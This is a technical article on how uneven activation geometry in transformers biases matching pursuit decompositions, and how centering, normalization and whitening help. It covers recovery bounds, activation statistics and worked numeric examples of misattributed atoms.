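# How Uneven Activation Geometry Biases Matching Pursuit, and What Centering, Normalization and Whitening Do About It

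## How matching pursuit picks atoms for an activation

Matching pursuit (MP) is a greedy method for writing a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large fixed collection. Stéphane Mallat and Zhifeng Zhang published it in 1993 for signal processing. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, now apply it to the vectors inside language and vision models. They hope that each vector in the collection stands for one concept, so that the few selected ones describe what the model represents at that point. MP selects vectors by inner product, which can depend mostly on properties of the model's vectors that have little to do with any particular input.

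The vectors usually come from a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Every layer adds its output to this vector. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. An activation, written x, is the value of this vector at one layer for one token. It has 512 numbers in the small model Pythia-70M and 5,120 in Qwen3.6-27B.

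According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than an activation has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. Decomposing an activation x therefore requires a dictionary with more candidate directions than dimensions. Each candidate direction is called an atom and written d. With that many atoms, infinitely many weighted sums reproduce x exactly. The useful sums have few terms. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) points out that finding the best set of k atoms is NP-hard, so practical methods approximate the best set.

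### The procedure

MP keeps track of a remainder r, the part of the activation that the selected atoms do not yet explain. (Signal-processing texts call it the residual, which invites confusion with the residual stream.) At the start r equals x. Assuming atoms of length one, each round runs as follows:

1. Score every atom by its inner product with the remainder, sᵢ = ⟨dᵢ, r⟩: multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up.
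2. Pick the atom j with the largest |sⱼ|.
3. Add sⱼ to the coefficient of atom j, and subtract its contribution: r ← r − sⱼdⱼ.

The loop stops after k rounds, or once the length of r falls below a threshold the user sets. If each atom dⱼ has length one, sⱼdⱼ is the multiple of dⱼ closest to r, and subtracting it from r lowers the squared length of r by sⱼ². The atom with the largest absolute score therefore reduces the error most in that round, and the error never rises.

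Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), also from 1993, changes the third step. After each pick it refits the coefficients of all atoms selected so far by least squares:

a = argmin ‖x − D_S a‖², then r = x − D_S a

where D_S is the matrix whose columns are the selected atoms. The new remainder is orthogonal to every one of them. In plain MP it is orthogonal only to the latest, so MP can come back to an atom it has already used.

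A nonnegative variant ignores negative inner products. In the version given by Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) in *A Bag of Concepts?*, each step picks the atom with the largest signed score, then refits the coefficients by least squares under the constraint a ≥ 0. The algorithm stops at k atoms or when no score is positive. The constraint is meant to make the coefficients easier to interpret. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) observes that "tiger", unlike "day", has no natural opposite, so a negative coefficient on it has no clear meaning.

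This example compares MP, OMP and the nonnegative variant on the activation x = (1, 2), with atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1). The atoms score 1, 2.2 and 2, so MP picks d₂ with coefficient 2.2, which leaves r = (−0.32, 0.24). Now d₁ scores −0.32 and d₃ scores 0.24. MP compares absolute values, so it picks d₁ with a negative coefficient and is left with (0, 0.24). OMP makes the same pick but refits both coefficients and reaches 2.5d₂ − 0.5d₁, which equals x. The nonnegative variant skips d₁ because its score is negative, picks d₃, and ends at about 1.67d₂ + 0.67d₃, which also equals x. If the network had built x as d₁ + 2d₃, all three methods would have picked a wrong atom first, because d₂ lies between the two true directions and has the largest inner product with x.

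Such mistakes depend on coherence, the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms. Valentin and colleagues cite a sufficient condition for OMP to find the right atoms, which is that x is an exact sum of k atoms and k < ½(1 + 1/coherence). In the example, the coherence is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, so the guarantee covers only activations made of a single atom. When a dictionary has several times as many atoms as dimensions, its coherence cannot fall much below one over the square root of the dimension. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 dimensions, the guarantee therefore ends at about 24 atoms, even if the dictionary's atoms are as spread out as possible. Pursuit may well succeed beyond that point, but no theorem of this kind guarantees it.

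### What "correlation" means here

Papers on pursuit often call the score a correlation, which is misleading. A correlation in the statistical sense subtracts means and divides by spreads, and a cosine divides by lengths. The pursuit score does neither:

⟨d, r⟩ = ‖d‖ · ‖r‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between atom and remainder. The length of r is the same for all atoms within a round and cannot change the pick. The length of d can, unless the user has scaled all atoms to length one. And nothing in the formula removes what all activations have in common. Centering and scaling happen only if the user adds them.

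### Three kinds of dictionary

The preprocessing a user should add before pursuit depends on where the atoms come from. Many dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to reconstruct each activation from a few learned directions. Its encoder computes the coefficients in one pass, and its decoder multiplies them by the learned directions and adds a learned offset, the decoder bias. A user can freeze the decoder and run pursuit in place of the encoder, as Mendoza-Smith (2026) does in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. Pursuit then has to start from x minus the decoder bias, because the atoms were trained to reconstruct only that difference.

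Matching pursuit can also be used during training. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE) in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, using a fixed number of MP rounds as the encoder. The companion paper *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the encoder first subtracts a learned bias, then repeatedly picks the atom with the largest signed score and subtracts its contribution. There are no separate encoder weights. Training adjusts the atoms and the bias to reduce the reconstruction error left after these rounds. On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more variance than one-pass SAEs at comparable numbers of active atoms. Raising k after training did not increase its error, as it often does for SAEs with a fixed k. Its dictionaries were more coherent than those of ordinary SAEs, but the atoms it selected together for one input were less alike. Most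 of this evidence comes from images, so we can't yet conclude much about the residual streams of language models.

Valentin and colleagues use a more classical training method, which alternates between running MP with the atoms fixed and refitting each atom to the errors of the samples that use it. On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the method was competitive with SAEs on six metrics of a standard benchmark, so atoms can evidently be learned without a one-pass encoder.

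Other dictionaries consist of stored activations. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, start with a few common activations and decompose each new one with the current dictionary. If the squared error exceeds a threshold, they scale the activation to length one and add it as an atom. (Their text describes MP, but the listing of the training loop calls OMP.) Each atom is labeled with the prompt and token it came from. Building a dictionary takes about a million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for an SAE, so they could build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. On Pythia models, reconstruction was mostly better than with the oldest SAE design but worse than with newer designs. On Gemma 2 2B, it was much worse than with SAEs.

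Some atoms in the decompositions are easier to interpret than others. For a token in a camera patent, ITDA returned an activation from a text on electronic imaging with coefficient 4.2, but also one from a sentence about pregnancy with coefficient 2.0, where the shared word was "information". ITDA compares absolute scores, so coefficients can be negative. One atom taken from the token "How" had a coefficient of 4.3 on questions beginning with that word and −3.6 on a sentence about a detox phase. The negative coefficient has no obvious interpretation. Leask and colleagues report that large negative values are exceedingly rare. A stored activation also contains whatever all activations share, which a learned atom need not contain.

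The remaining dictionaries assign an atom to each word or concept in advance. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* works with CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in a common space. It writes image embeddings as nonnegative sums of text embeddings for 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases, and treats this as a general sparse recovery problem. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) uses OMP on such dictionaries and describes each round as finding the concept that best explains what is left. For language models, Gurnee and colleagues compute one direction per vocabulary token, the direction that on average across many contexts most directly raises the model's tendency to produce that token, now or later. These directions form the J-lens dictionary, to which Dawlah and colleagues apply nonnegative OMP.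 Their formula does not divide by atom length, and they use raw activations. Sums of a few such atoms account for only 6 to 7% of the variance of activations, so pursuit here serves more to name concepts than to reconstruct x.

Implementations differ in ways that bear on preprocessing:

| Work | Atoms | Starting vector | Pick | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendoza-Smith | SAE decoder directions | x minus decoder bias | largest absolute score in the listing, largest signed score in the code | least-squares refit |
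| Costa and colleagues | learned through MP | x minus learned bias | largest signed score | no refit |
| Leask and colleagues | stored activations | x | largest absolute score | no refit in the MP listing |
| Dawlah and colleagues | one per vocabulary token | x | largest positive score | nonnegative refit |

### The one-pass encoder as a first step of pursuit

Much of what researchers know about preprocessing comes from SAEs, so it matters how far an SAE encoder resembles pursuit. The encoder computes

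z = σ(Wᵀ(x − b) + c)

where the columns of W are encoder directions, b and c are learned biases, and σ sets most entries to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest (TopK). Suppose that W equals the dictionary and c is zero. Then Wᵀ(x − b) is the list of scores in the first round of pursuit on x − b, and the top entry is the atom that pursuit with signed scores would pick first.

From the second atom on, the two differ. When pursuit subtracts sⱼdⱼ, every other score changes:

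new sᵢ = old sᵢ − sⱼ⟨dᵢ, dⱼ⟩

Subtracting dⱼ's contribution lowers the score of any atom that scored high only because it resembles dⱼ. In the example above, d₃'s score falls from 2 to 0.24. A TopK encoder with k = 2 doesn't make this correction, so it would select d₂ and d₃ with coefficients 2.2 and 2 and reconstruct x as (1.32, 3.76) instead of (1, 2). For this reason, Costa and colleagues note that recovery in one pass is guaranteed only when the dictionary has low coherence.

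A trained encoder can partly correct for a distorted inner product. Its directions W usually differ from the decoder's, and the bias c can lower the scores of atoms that tend to score misleadingly high. Pursuit over a fixed dictionary can't learn such corrections because it has no trainable parameters. A distortion that an SAE compensates for during training may therefore affect pursuit in full, and a preprocessing step that makes little difference to an SAE may still matter for pursuit.

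Mendoza-Smith compared trained encoders with OMP on the same frozen dictionaries. Each had 4,096 atoms for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 7, 50 or 200 nonzero entries per atom, and an encoder that reuses the decoder's directions. OMP's reconstruction error was 15 to 25% lower than the trained encoder's at every setting, measured as ‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖, where x̂ is the rebuilt activation. With 7 nonzero entries per atom and k = 64, the error fell from 0.533 to 0.452, and for an ordinary SAE with dense atoms it fell from 0.343 to 0.270.

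In a further run on the 7-entry dictionary, on different hardware, the encoder's error was 0.570. When OMP picked all 64 atoms at once and refitted only their coefficients, the error was 0.546, and about 82% of its picks matched the encoder's. Picking one atom at a time lowered the error to 0.458, so roughly four fifths of the improvement came from updating the remainder between picks. It was also much slower than the encoder, processing 13,000 tokens per second compared with 1.8 million.

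On larger models, Mendoza-Smith measured how much of the model's predictive performance remains when x̂ replaces x, on a scale from 0 (a zero vector) to 1 (the intact activation). With 7-entry atoms, OMP raised the score from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama-3.2-1B. With small dense dictionaries of 240 or 816 atoms in 2,048 dimensions, OMP raised it by less than 0.01. These results fit the coherence explanation, because a dictionary with fewer atoms than dimensions has room to keep them apart.

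These experiments test pursuit itself, but on atoms that a one-pass encoder helped to train. A lower error also does not show that pursuit selected the right atoms. The experiments used unwhitened activations, and whitening would have evened out their variance across directions.

Updating the remainder corrects for overlap between atoms, but not for distortions in the inner product that come from the activations themselves. Three properties of transformer activations can cause these distortions. First, the activations share a large mean, so an atom that points along the mean can score high on almost any token. Second, a few outlier coordinates have far larger values than the rest, and because the inner product is a sum over coordinates, they can outweigh all the others. Third, the activations vary in length, which affects when an error threshold stops the pursuit and, if stored activations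 serve as atoms without rescaling, which atom the pursuit selects.

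## Measuring the mean, the outliers and the lengths before decomposing

A few statistics on a sample of activations show how strongly a layer has each of these three properties. They depend only on the activations, so they are as useful for pursuit as for SAEs. The sample should come from the same layer, the same kind of text and the same tokenizer settings as the activations being decomposed, and it needs many more tokens than the activation has dimensions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) used 50,000 tokens per model to estimate the direction along which activations vary most.

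In the formulas below, μ is the mean activation and σ is the vector of per-dimension standard deviations. λⱼ is the j-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix and equals the variance along the j-th principal component. The first component, PC1, is the direction of greatest variance.

| Measurement | Formula | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | mean of ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖) over random pairs of tokens | High: all tokens point in nearly the same direction |
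| Mean-to-spread ratio | γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖ | High: the shared mean outweighs the differences between tokens in the scores |
| PC1 share | w₁ = λ₁ / Σλⱼ | High: one direction dominates the variance, and with it the reconstruction error |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ), with pⱼ = λⱼ / Σλ | Low: a few directions hold nearly all the variance, which can be a reason to whiten |
| Token lengths | longest ‖x‖ / median ‖x‖, and the share of tokens above 10 times the median | High: a few tokens can determine the mean and PC1 |
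| Per-dimension mean | μⱼ / σⱼ | Far from zero: coordinate j is nearly the same on every token |
| Per-dimension excess kurtosis | mean of ((xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ)⁴, minus 3 | High: coordinate j takes extreme values on rare tokens |

### How γ relates to the average cosine

The first two measurements largely duplicate each other. Draw two tokens x and y independently. Their inner product is ‖μ‖² on average. The average squared length of an activation is ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², because ‖σ‖² adds up the variances of all dimensions and so equals the mean squared distance from μ. If all tokens have about this length, the product ‖x‖ ‖y‖ is also about ‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖², which gives

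average cosine ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + ‖σ‖²) = γ² / (1 + γ²)

The average cosine is 0.5 at γ = 1 and 0.9 at γ = 3, but then changes little, reaching 0.985 at γ = 8 and 0.996 at γ = 15. This makes γ the better measure for layers with a large mean. When a paper gives only the average cosine c, γ is roughly √(c / (1 − c)).

γ depends on the length of the mean, and not on how many coordinates contribute to it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that one dimension with a mean of 1,000 gives the same γ as ten dimensions with means of 316. The same is true of pursuit, since rotating the activations and the atoms together leaves every inner product unchanged. The per-dimension means are still useful for finding out which coordinates are responsible.

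Simon and colleagues normalize each token before computing γ. A token's length doesn't affect which atom scores highest, but a few very long tokens inflate σ more than μ, which makes γ too low on raw activations. In the vision model DINOv3-7B, normalizing raised γ by a median factor of 5.3 across layers, and by a factor of 16.9 at one layer. The median factor was 2.5 in GPT-2 and only 1.1 in the protein model ESM3, whose tokens have similar lengths. With normalization, γ is a good predictor of the share of SAE atoms that never activate, but without it the two were negatively correlated in DINOv3-7B.

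### Constant dimensions and spikes

Researchers use "outlier" for two different things, and a layer can have both. The first is a small set of coordinates that are large and nearly constant on every token. The second is a small set of coordinates that take extreme values, called massive activations, on a few tokens, often the first one of a text, and ordinary values elsewhere.

Two artificial data sets show how differently a constant offset and a rare outlier appear in the measurements. Both consist of 100-token texts whose activations have 100 dimensions, each varying independently around zero with standard deviation 1. In the first data set, coordinate 1 is then raised by 30 on every token. In the second, it is raised by 300 on only the first token of each text.

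| Measurement | 30 on every token | 300 on the first token only |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.9 | about 0 |
| γ, raw | 3 | 0.1 |
| γ, after scaling tokens to length one | 3 | 0.01 |
| PC1 share, raw | 1% | 90% |
| PC1 share, after scaling tokens to length one | 1% | 2% |
| Effective rank, raw | 100 | 2.2 |
| Longest / median length | 1.1 | 30 |
| Mean of coordinate 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Excess kurtosis of coordinate 1 | 0 | 95 |

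The constant offset shows up in γ and the average cosine but not in PC1's share, because the covariance matrix describes only deviations from the mean. The spikes show up in PC1's share but not in γ or the average cosine, and they almost disappear once all tokens have the same length. A user who measures only normalized activations can therefore miss the spikes, and one who looks only at PC1 can miss a mean that dominates every score. It is safest to compute γ on normalized tokens, and to compute PC1's share and the effective rank both with and without normalization.

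Matching pursuit picks an atom along coordinate 1 first on almost every token of the first data set, because the atom scores about 30 on all of them. In the second data set, pursuit picks it first on one token in a hundred, and on the rest the atom has no special advantage.

Kurtosis has to be computed separately for each coordinate. Pooling all 100 coordinates gives the first data set an excess kurtosis of about 77, although none of them has heavy tails, because the values of the single large coordinate look like rare extremes among the rest.

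*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) uses two further measures. The fixed-dimension ratio is the largest mean absolute value of any coordinate divided by the median across coordinates. It is 38 in the first data set and about 5 in the second. Start-token concentration is the size of the most prominent coordinate on the first token divided by its size over all tokens. It is 1 in the first data set and 79 in the second, so it separates the two cases more clearly.

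Spikes can also create part of the mean in a real layer. In the second data set, both μ and PC1 point along coordinate 1, although 99% of the tokens have no offset. Delisle and Tan found a similar alignment at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, with an absolute cosine of 0.949 between PC1 and the mean. The absolute correlation between a token's PC1 coefficient and its length was above 0.999. Recomputing μ without the longest tokens shows how much of it comes from ordinary tokens.

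### Published values

Delisle and Tan measured PC1's share on raw activations from Wikipedia text. At the middle layer it was 0.70 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.78 in Gemma-2-2B, 0.93 in Pythia-160M, 0.96 in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B, 0.97 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.999 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The vision model DINOv2-base also reached 0.96. Model size doesn't explain the order, since Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B are similar in size but at opposite ends.

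The share also changes with depth. The table gives it in percent, with the layer number (counted from 0) in brackets:

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 9.8 (0) | 92.4 (6) | 64.0 (11) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 93.8 (3) | 93.0 (12) | 11.1 (23) |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.7 (7) | 99.1 (18) | 75.0 (30) |

In Pythia-160M, PC1's share of the variance jumps from 21% after layer 1 to 93% after layer 3. In three copies of the model with random weights, it stayed between 3.7% and 5.1% at every layer, so the dominant direction comes from training. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 holds nearly all the variance at layer 12 but about a ninth of it at the last layer, so a value measured at one layer can be very misleading about another.

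These numbers depend on how the text is fed to the model and which positions are counted. For Gemma-2-2B, the share at the middle layer was 77% with the usual start-of-text token and 9% without it, but in Llama-3.1-8B it stayed above 96% either way. In Pythia-160M, it fell from 88% to 33% when the context grew from 128 to 2,049 tokens, presumably because extreme tokens are rarer in long texts. Leaving out the first position lowered the share from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 but hardly changed it in Qwen-2.5-7B.

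Measuring the lengths confirmed that a small group of tokens is responsible for PC1's large share in some models. At layers 7 and 18 of Qwen3-8B, about 0.8% of tokens had activations more than 5 times the median length. Raising the cutoff to 10 or 20 times removed the same share, so there is evidently a wide gap between these tokens and the rest. Removing them reduced PC1's share to less than 3%.

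Simon and colleagues computed γ for 454 model-layer pairs from language, vision, protein and genomic models. In GPT-2, γ was below 1 at the middle layer. In ESM3, it was about 8 at layer 24 and about 15 at layer 9. It was also about 15 in AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. AlphaFold3's raw mean was 160 times as long as the one at ESM3's layer 9, but γ is designed not to reflect that difference. By the formula above, the average cosine would be below 0.5 in GPT-2 and above 0.99 in AlphaFold3.

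GPT-2 therefore has a moderate γ and an extreme PC1 share, much like the second artificial data set. Consistent with this, Simon and colleagues found that the effective rank of its normalized activations at layer 11 was 46% of the number of dimensions, compared with 31% in Pythia-410M at layer 18. In each model, this was the layer where the most SAE atoms stayed unused after centering. In the first layers of several protein and vision models, the effective rank was below 2%, and in the genomic model Evo1 it was 0.07%, with 4 of 4,096 components holding 99% of the variance. Normalizing the tokens would not help in these models, because these values were already measured on normalized tokens.

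Per-dimension kurtosis was mostly low in the same study, but it reached about 1.4 in the middle layers of ESM3. At layer 29, where kurtosis was 1.1, the largest deviation from the mean among 100,000 tokens was typically 8 standard deviations along a random direction, compared with 4.3 for normally distributed values. On such rare tokens, content can outweigh the mean even when the mean appears decisive from γ alone.

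Earlier work relied on the average cosine between pairs of activations. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) computed it for eight language models. It was above zero at all layers of the GPT-2 models, although in the two largest it started low and grew over the first few layers. It was substantial in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX and much lower in the Llama-2 models. The average cosine can be low even when a model has outliers. Llama-2 7B has massive activations that exceed typical values by orders of magnitude, but they occur on few tokens, and the cosine divides out vector length.

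### Where the outliers come from

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations through Llama and Qwen models, counting attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so each layer has two blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks writes extreme values into the residual stream, and the 62nd writes values of the opposite sign that cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 blocks creates the extreme values, and the 70th and 72nd cancel them. The blocks in between add comparatively little to the affected coordinates. This matches the rise and fall of PC1's share with depth.

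The extreme values come mainly from feed-forward blocks. For an affected coordinate, the output of such a block is approximately

output ≈ λ ⟨s, h⟩²

where h is the normalized input, s a fixed direction and λ here a very large factor. Few tokens align with s, so few tokens spike. Since all affected coordinates share nearly the same s, they spike together and in almost fixed proportions. The spikes therefore lie along a single direction, which explains how one principal component can hold 99.9% of the variance.

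Spikes tend to occur on attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention whatever they contain. One explanation for sinks is that each head's attention weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. Normalization links spikes to sinks. In most current language models, each block reads a normalized copy of the residual stream but adds its output to the unnormalized stream (the "pre-norm" design). Large values can therefore persist from block to block, while the normalized copy of a spiking token is almost the same vector every time, which attention heads can use as a fixed target.

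Models can depend heavily on these values. When Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of one early feed-forward block in Llama-3.1-8B, the prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 10.9 nats, while removing a random direction left it unchanged. Preprocessing for pursuit doesn't affect the model's loss, because it changes only a copy of the activation.

The origin of the constant dimensions is less clear. Simon and colleagues cite research that attributes outlier dimensions to the optimizer and the architecture, but they consider it an open question why the severity differs so much between models. Adam, the optimizer used to train most transformers, plausibly contributes. It scales each parameter's update by that parameter's gradient history, which treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions and could favor large values in single coordinates over values spread across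 many.

Several changes to the architecture reduce outliers. Sun and colleagues report that a different normalization setup can suppress massive activations without removing attention sinks or making the model worse at predicting text. Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters and compared them at matched loss. In the larger model, normalizing the queries and keys that attention compares (QK-normalization) lowered the fixed-dimension ratio from 28.3 to 6.8. In vision transformers, extra "register" tokens can take over the role of the extreme tokens. Delisle and Tan found that PC1's share was 4% in a DINOv2 model trained with registers and 96% in one trained without them. The ratio of longest to median length was 1.7 with registers and 57 without.

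Vemula also tested a more radical redesign that splits the residual stream into a scratch stream and a protected stream, from which the model makes its prediction. If outliers arose only because one stream serves both purposes, the protected stream should have none. At 290 million parameters, its fixed-dimension ratio fell to 7.0, but its start-token concentration was 3.4, compared with 1.0 in the standard model. Vemula concludes that the model needs the outlier and rebuilds it wherever it reads out its answer. The models are small, so this may not hold at larger scales. The type of outlier also seems to have changed. A concentration of 1.0 means that the coordinate was about as large on other tokens as on the first, as with a constant dimension, while 3.4 is closer to a spike. An architecture that reduces one kind of outlier can leave or strengthen the other, so the layer in question still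 has to be measured.

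## How a large mean direction changes which atoms are picked

A large mean affects pursuit through the selection score. Write the activation as x = μ + s, where s is the content of the token, meaning its deviation from the mean. In the first round, the score of an atom d is then

⟨d, x⟩ = ⟨d, μ⟩ + ⟨d, s⟩

The constant part ⟨d, μ⟩ is the same for every token, and only the content part ⟨d, s⟩ depends on the input. Simon and colleagues use this split to explain why many SAE atoms never activate, and the split also applies to the first round of pursuit.

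### When the constant part decides the pick

Take an atom b that belongs to the content and an atom a that doesn't. Nonnegative pursuit prefers a when

⟨a, μ⟩ − ⟨b, μ⟩ > ⟨b, s⟩ − ⟨a, s⟩

Only differences between the atoms' constant parts affect their ranking. If all atoms had the same inner product with μ, even a very long mean would leave the ranking unchanged.

Ordinary pursuit compares absolute values, so it picks a over b when |⟨a, μ⟩ + ⟨a, s⟩| > |⟨b, μ⟩ + ⟨b, s⟩|. An atom that points away from the mean can then score as high as one that points along it, and if picked, it gets a negative coefficient. The two terms can also cancel. If ⟨b, μ⟩ = −5 and ⟨b, s⟩ = 5, b scores zero, and neither variant picks it even though its concept is clearly present.

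How long the mean must be to change which atoms are picked depends on the dictionary. Among 16,384 random unit-length atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the one best aligned with μ has a cosine of about 0.08 with it. That atom outscores any atom orthogonal to μ whose coefficient in the content is below 0.08‖μ‖. If the content consists of 50 orthogonal atoms with equal coefficients, each coefficient is about 0.14‖σ‖, so the atom best aligned with μ outscores them once γ exceeds about 1.8. Subtracting it removes only 0.7% of the mean's squared length, and after 64 such picks nearly two thirds would remain.

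A dictionary with an atom exactly along μ does much better. Pursuit picks that atom first on almost every token, and the remainder is s without its component along μ. This uses up one of the k picks and loses whatever content lay in that direction, but the later picks no longer depend on the mean. Atoms that point partly along the mean and partly along something else are more harmful.

### A perfect reconstruction with the wrong sign

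Let μ = (10, 0), and let the dictionary consist of a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0, 1). The token's content is 3b, so x = (10, 3).

| Atom | Constant part | Content part | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The content part alone would favor b, but the constant part makes a's score much higher. Pursuit picks a with coefficient 8.4, which leaves r = (4.96, −3.72), and b now scores −3.72. OMP adds b and refits both coefficients, ending at 16.7a − 10.3b. This reconstructs x perfectly, but b's coefficient is −10.3 when its true value is 3. Plain MP alternates between the two atoms and approaches the same coefficients. Nonnegative MP stops after a because no score is positive, which leaves 35% of the squared length of x unexplained.

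Subtracting μ first leaves (0, 3). Then b scores 3 and a scores 2.4, so pursuit picks b in the first step with coefficient 3, and the residual is zero.

With the same dictionary, suppose the content is t·b, where t is the amount of the concept. OMP gives b the coefficient t − 13.3. A token without the concept gets −13.3 and a token with t = 3 gets −10.3, so b has the larger absolute coefficient where the concept is absent. Differences in b's coefficient between tokens are still correct, so comparisons across tokens can still be valid even though the list of atoms for any single token is misleading. Nonnegative MP doesn't pick b until t exceeds 13.3, and picks it first only when t exceeds 30, three times the length of the mean.

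OMP's answer is numerically correct, because 16.7a − 10.3b is the only way to write x with these two atoms. The problem is that the dictionary has to represent the mean as well as the content. *Sign preservation analysis of orthogonal greedy algorithms* proves that OMP's coefficients have the correct sign after every pick if the input is a nonnegative sum of k atoms, possibly with noise, and the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). The theorem doesn't apply here because, with the mean included, x isn't a nonnegative sum of a and b. Adding the atom (1, 0) would solve the problem in this example, because OMP would pick it with coefficient 10 and then b with coefficient 3.

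### Stored activations as atoms

When the atoms are activations, as in the ITDA dictionaries of Leask and colleagues, every atom contains the mean. At γ = 3, the average cosine between two activations is about 0.9, so a dictionary of randomly chosen activations would have a coherence M of at least about 0.9. ITDA adds only activations that the existing atoms reconstruct badly, which may keep the atoms somewhat further apart, but they still contain the mean.

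Suppose μ = (10, 0, 0) and two concepts contribute p = (0, 3, 0) and q = (0, 0, 3). The dictionary holds the activations μ + p and μ + q, scaled to length one, and the token to decompose, x = (10, 3, 3), contains both concepts. The two atoms have a cosine of 0.92. They tie in the first round, and if MP picks the one with p, its coefficient is 10.4 and the remainder is (0, 0, 3). The other atom then gets a coefficient of only 0.86, even though its concept is equally strong, because most of its length lies along the mean, which the first atom has already removed.

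Refitting makes both coefficients 5.4, but the reconstruction is (10.4, 1.6, 1.6), which contains only about half of each concept. Larger coefficients would add too much of the mean, which x contains only once. The squared error is less than 4% of the squared length of x, although 23% of the content's squared length is missing. Reconstructing x exactly would require a third atom close to the mean, with a negative coefficient. Large negative coefficients are rare in ITDA, so its decompositions probably seldom include this correction.

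In this example pursuit at least finds the right atoms, because both contain the same share of the mean. In real activations that share varies, and activations with little content of their own are closest in direction to the mean. Suppose a token's content is a third as long as μ, and all contents are orthogonal to μ. A stored activation whose content is half as long as μ and has a cosine of 0.5 with the token's content scores 0.969‖μ‖. Another whose content is a fifth as long as μ and orthogonal to the token's content scores 0.981‖μ‖, so pursuit picks the unrelated activation.

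### How little the recovery guarantee covers

Tropp (2004) proved in *Greed is Good* that OMP recovers exact sums of k atoms when k < (1 + 1/M)/2. As long as all picks so far were right, the remainder lies in the span of the right atoms. A wrong atom's projection onto that span is a weighted sum of the right atoms, so its score is the same weighted sum of their scores. If the absolute weights add up to less than 1, the wrong atom's score can't reach the largest of those scores, and OMP picks another right atom. With k right atoms, the absolute weights add up to at most kM / (1 − (k − 1)M), which is below 1 exactly when k < (1 + 1/M)/2. The same argument works for plain MP.

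For M = 0.9, the limit is (1 + 1.11)/2 = 1.06, so the theorem guarantees recovery only when x is a multiple of a single atom. With two atoms, the bound on the weights is 1.8/0.1 = 18, but it must be below 1. The theorem guarantees recovery for two atoms only if M < 1/3, and the average cosine of raw activations reaches 1/3 at γ ≈ 0.71.

Further assumptions don't help much at this level of coherence. *Relaxed Recovery Conditions for OMP/OLS by Exploiting both Coherence and Decay* (Herzet, Drémeau and Soussen, 2014) shows that the condition relaxes toward M < 1/k when some coefficients are much larger than others. It also proves that no condition based on coherence alone can do better. At M = 0.9, the relaxed condition still allows only one atom.

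Nonnegative coefficients don't raise the limit either. *Recovering Non-negative and Combined Sparse Representations* (Ramamurthy, Thiagarajan and Spanias, 2013) studies dictionaries whose atoms all have a positive inner product with some common vector, as raw stored activations usually have with μ when γ is large. If a signal has a nonnegative representation in such a dictionary with fewer than (1 + 1/M)/2 atoms, the same threshold as Tropp's, then it has no other nonnegative representation, so any method that finds an exact nonnegative representation finds the right one.

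These are worst-case bounds, so pursuit can succeed even when they are not met. Suppose the atoms share the mean equally and are otherwise orthogonal, so every pair has a cosine of 0.9. The absolute weights in Tropp's argument then sum to 0.9k/(0.1 + 0.9k), which is below 1 for every k. OMP recovers sums of any number of these atoms, because the mean adds the same amount to every score. But such a dictionary can't have more atoms than dimensions, and, unlike a real activation, a sum of k of its atoms contains the mean k times.

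Other work finds that greedy selection does better than the coherence bounds suggest. Tropp (2005), in *Average-Case Analysis of Greedy Pursuit*, notes that performance is typically far better on random inputs than on the worst ones. This result is only partly reassuring here, because the mean is the same on every token and doesn't average out. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, observe that greedy methods often work very well even on highly correlated variables, and that bounds based on coherence are usually the weakest available. They propose the submodularity ratio, which compares the separate improvements from several variables with the improvement from adding them all at once, and find that it predicts performance better. But they measure performance by how well the selected variables fit the target, and the sign-reversal example shows that the fit can be perfect when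 the interpretation is wrong.

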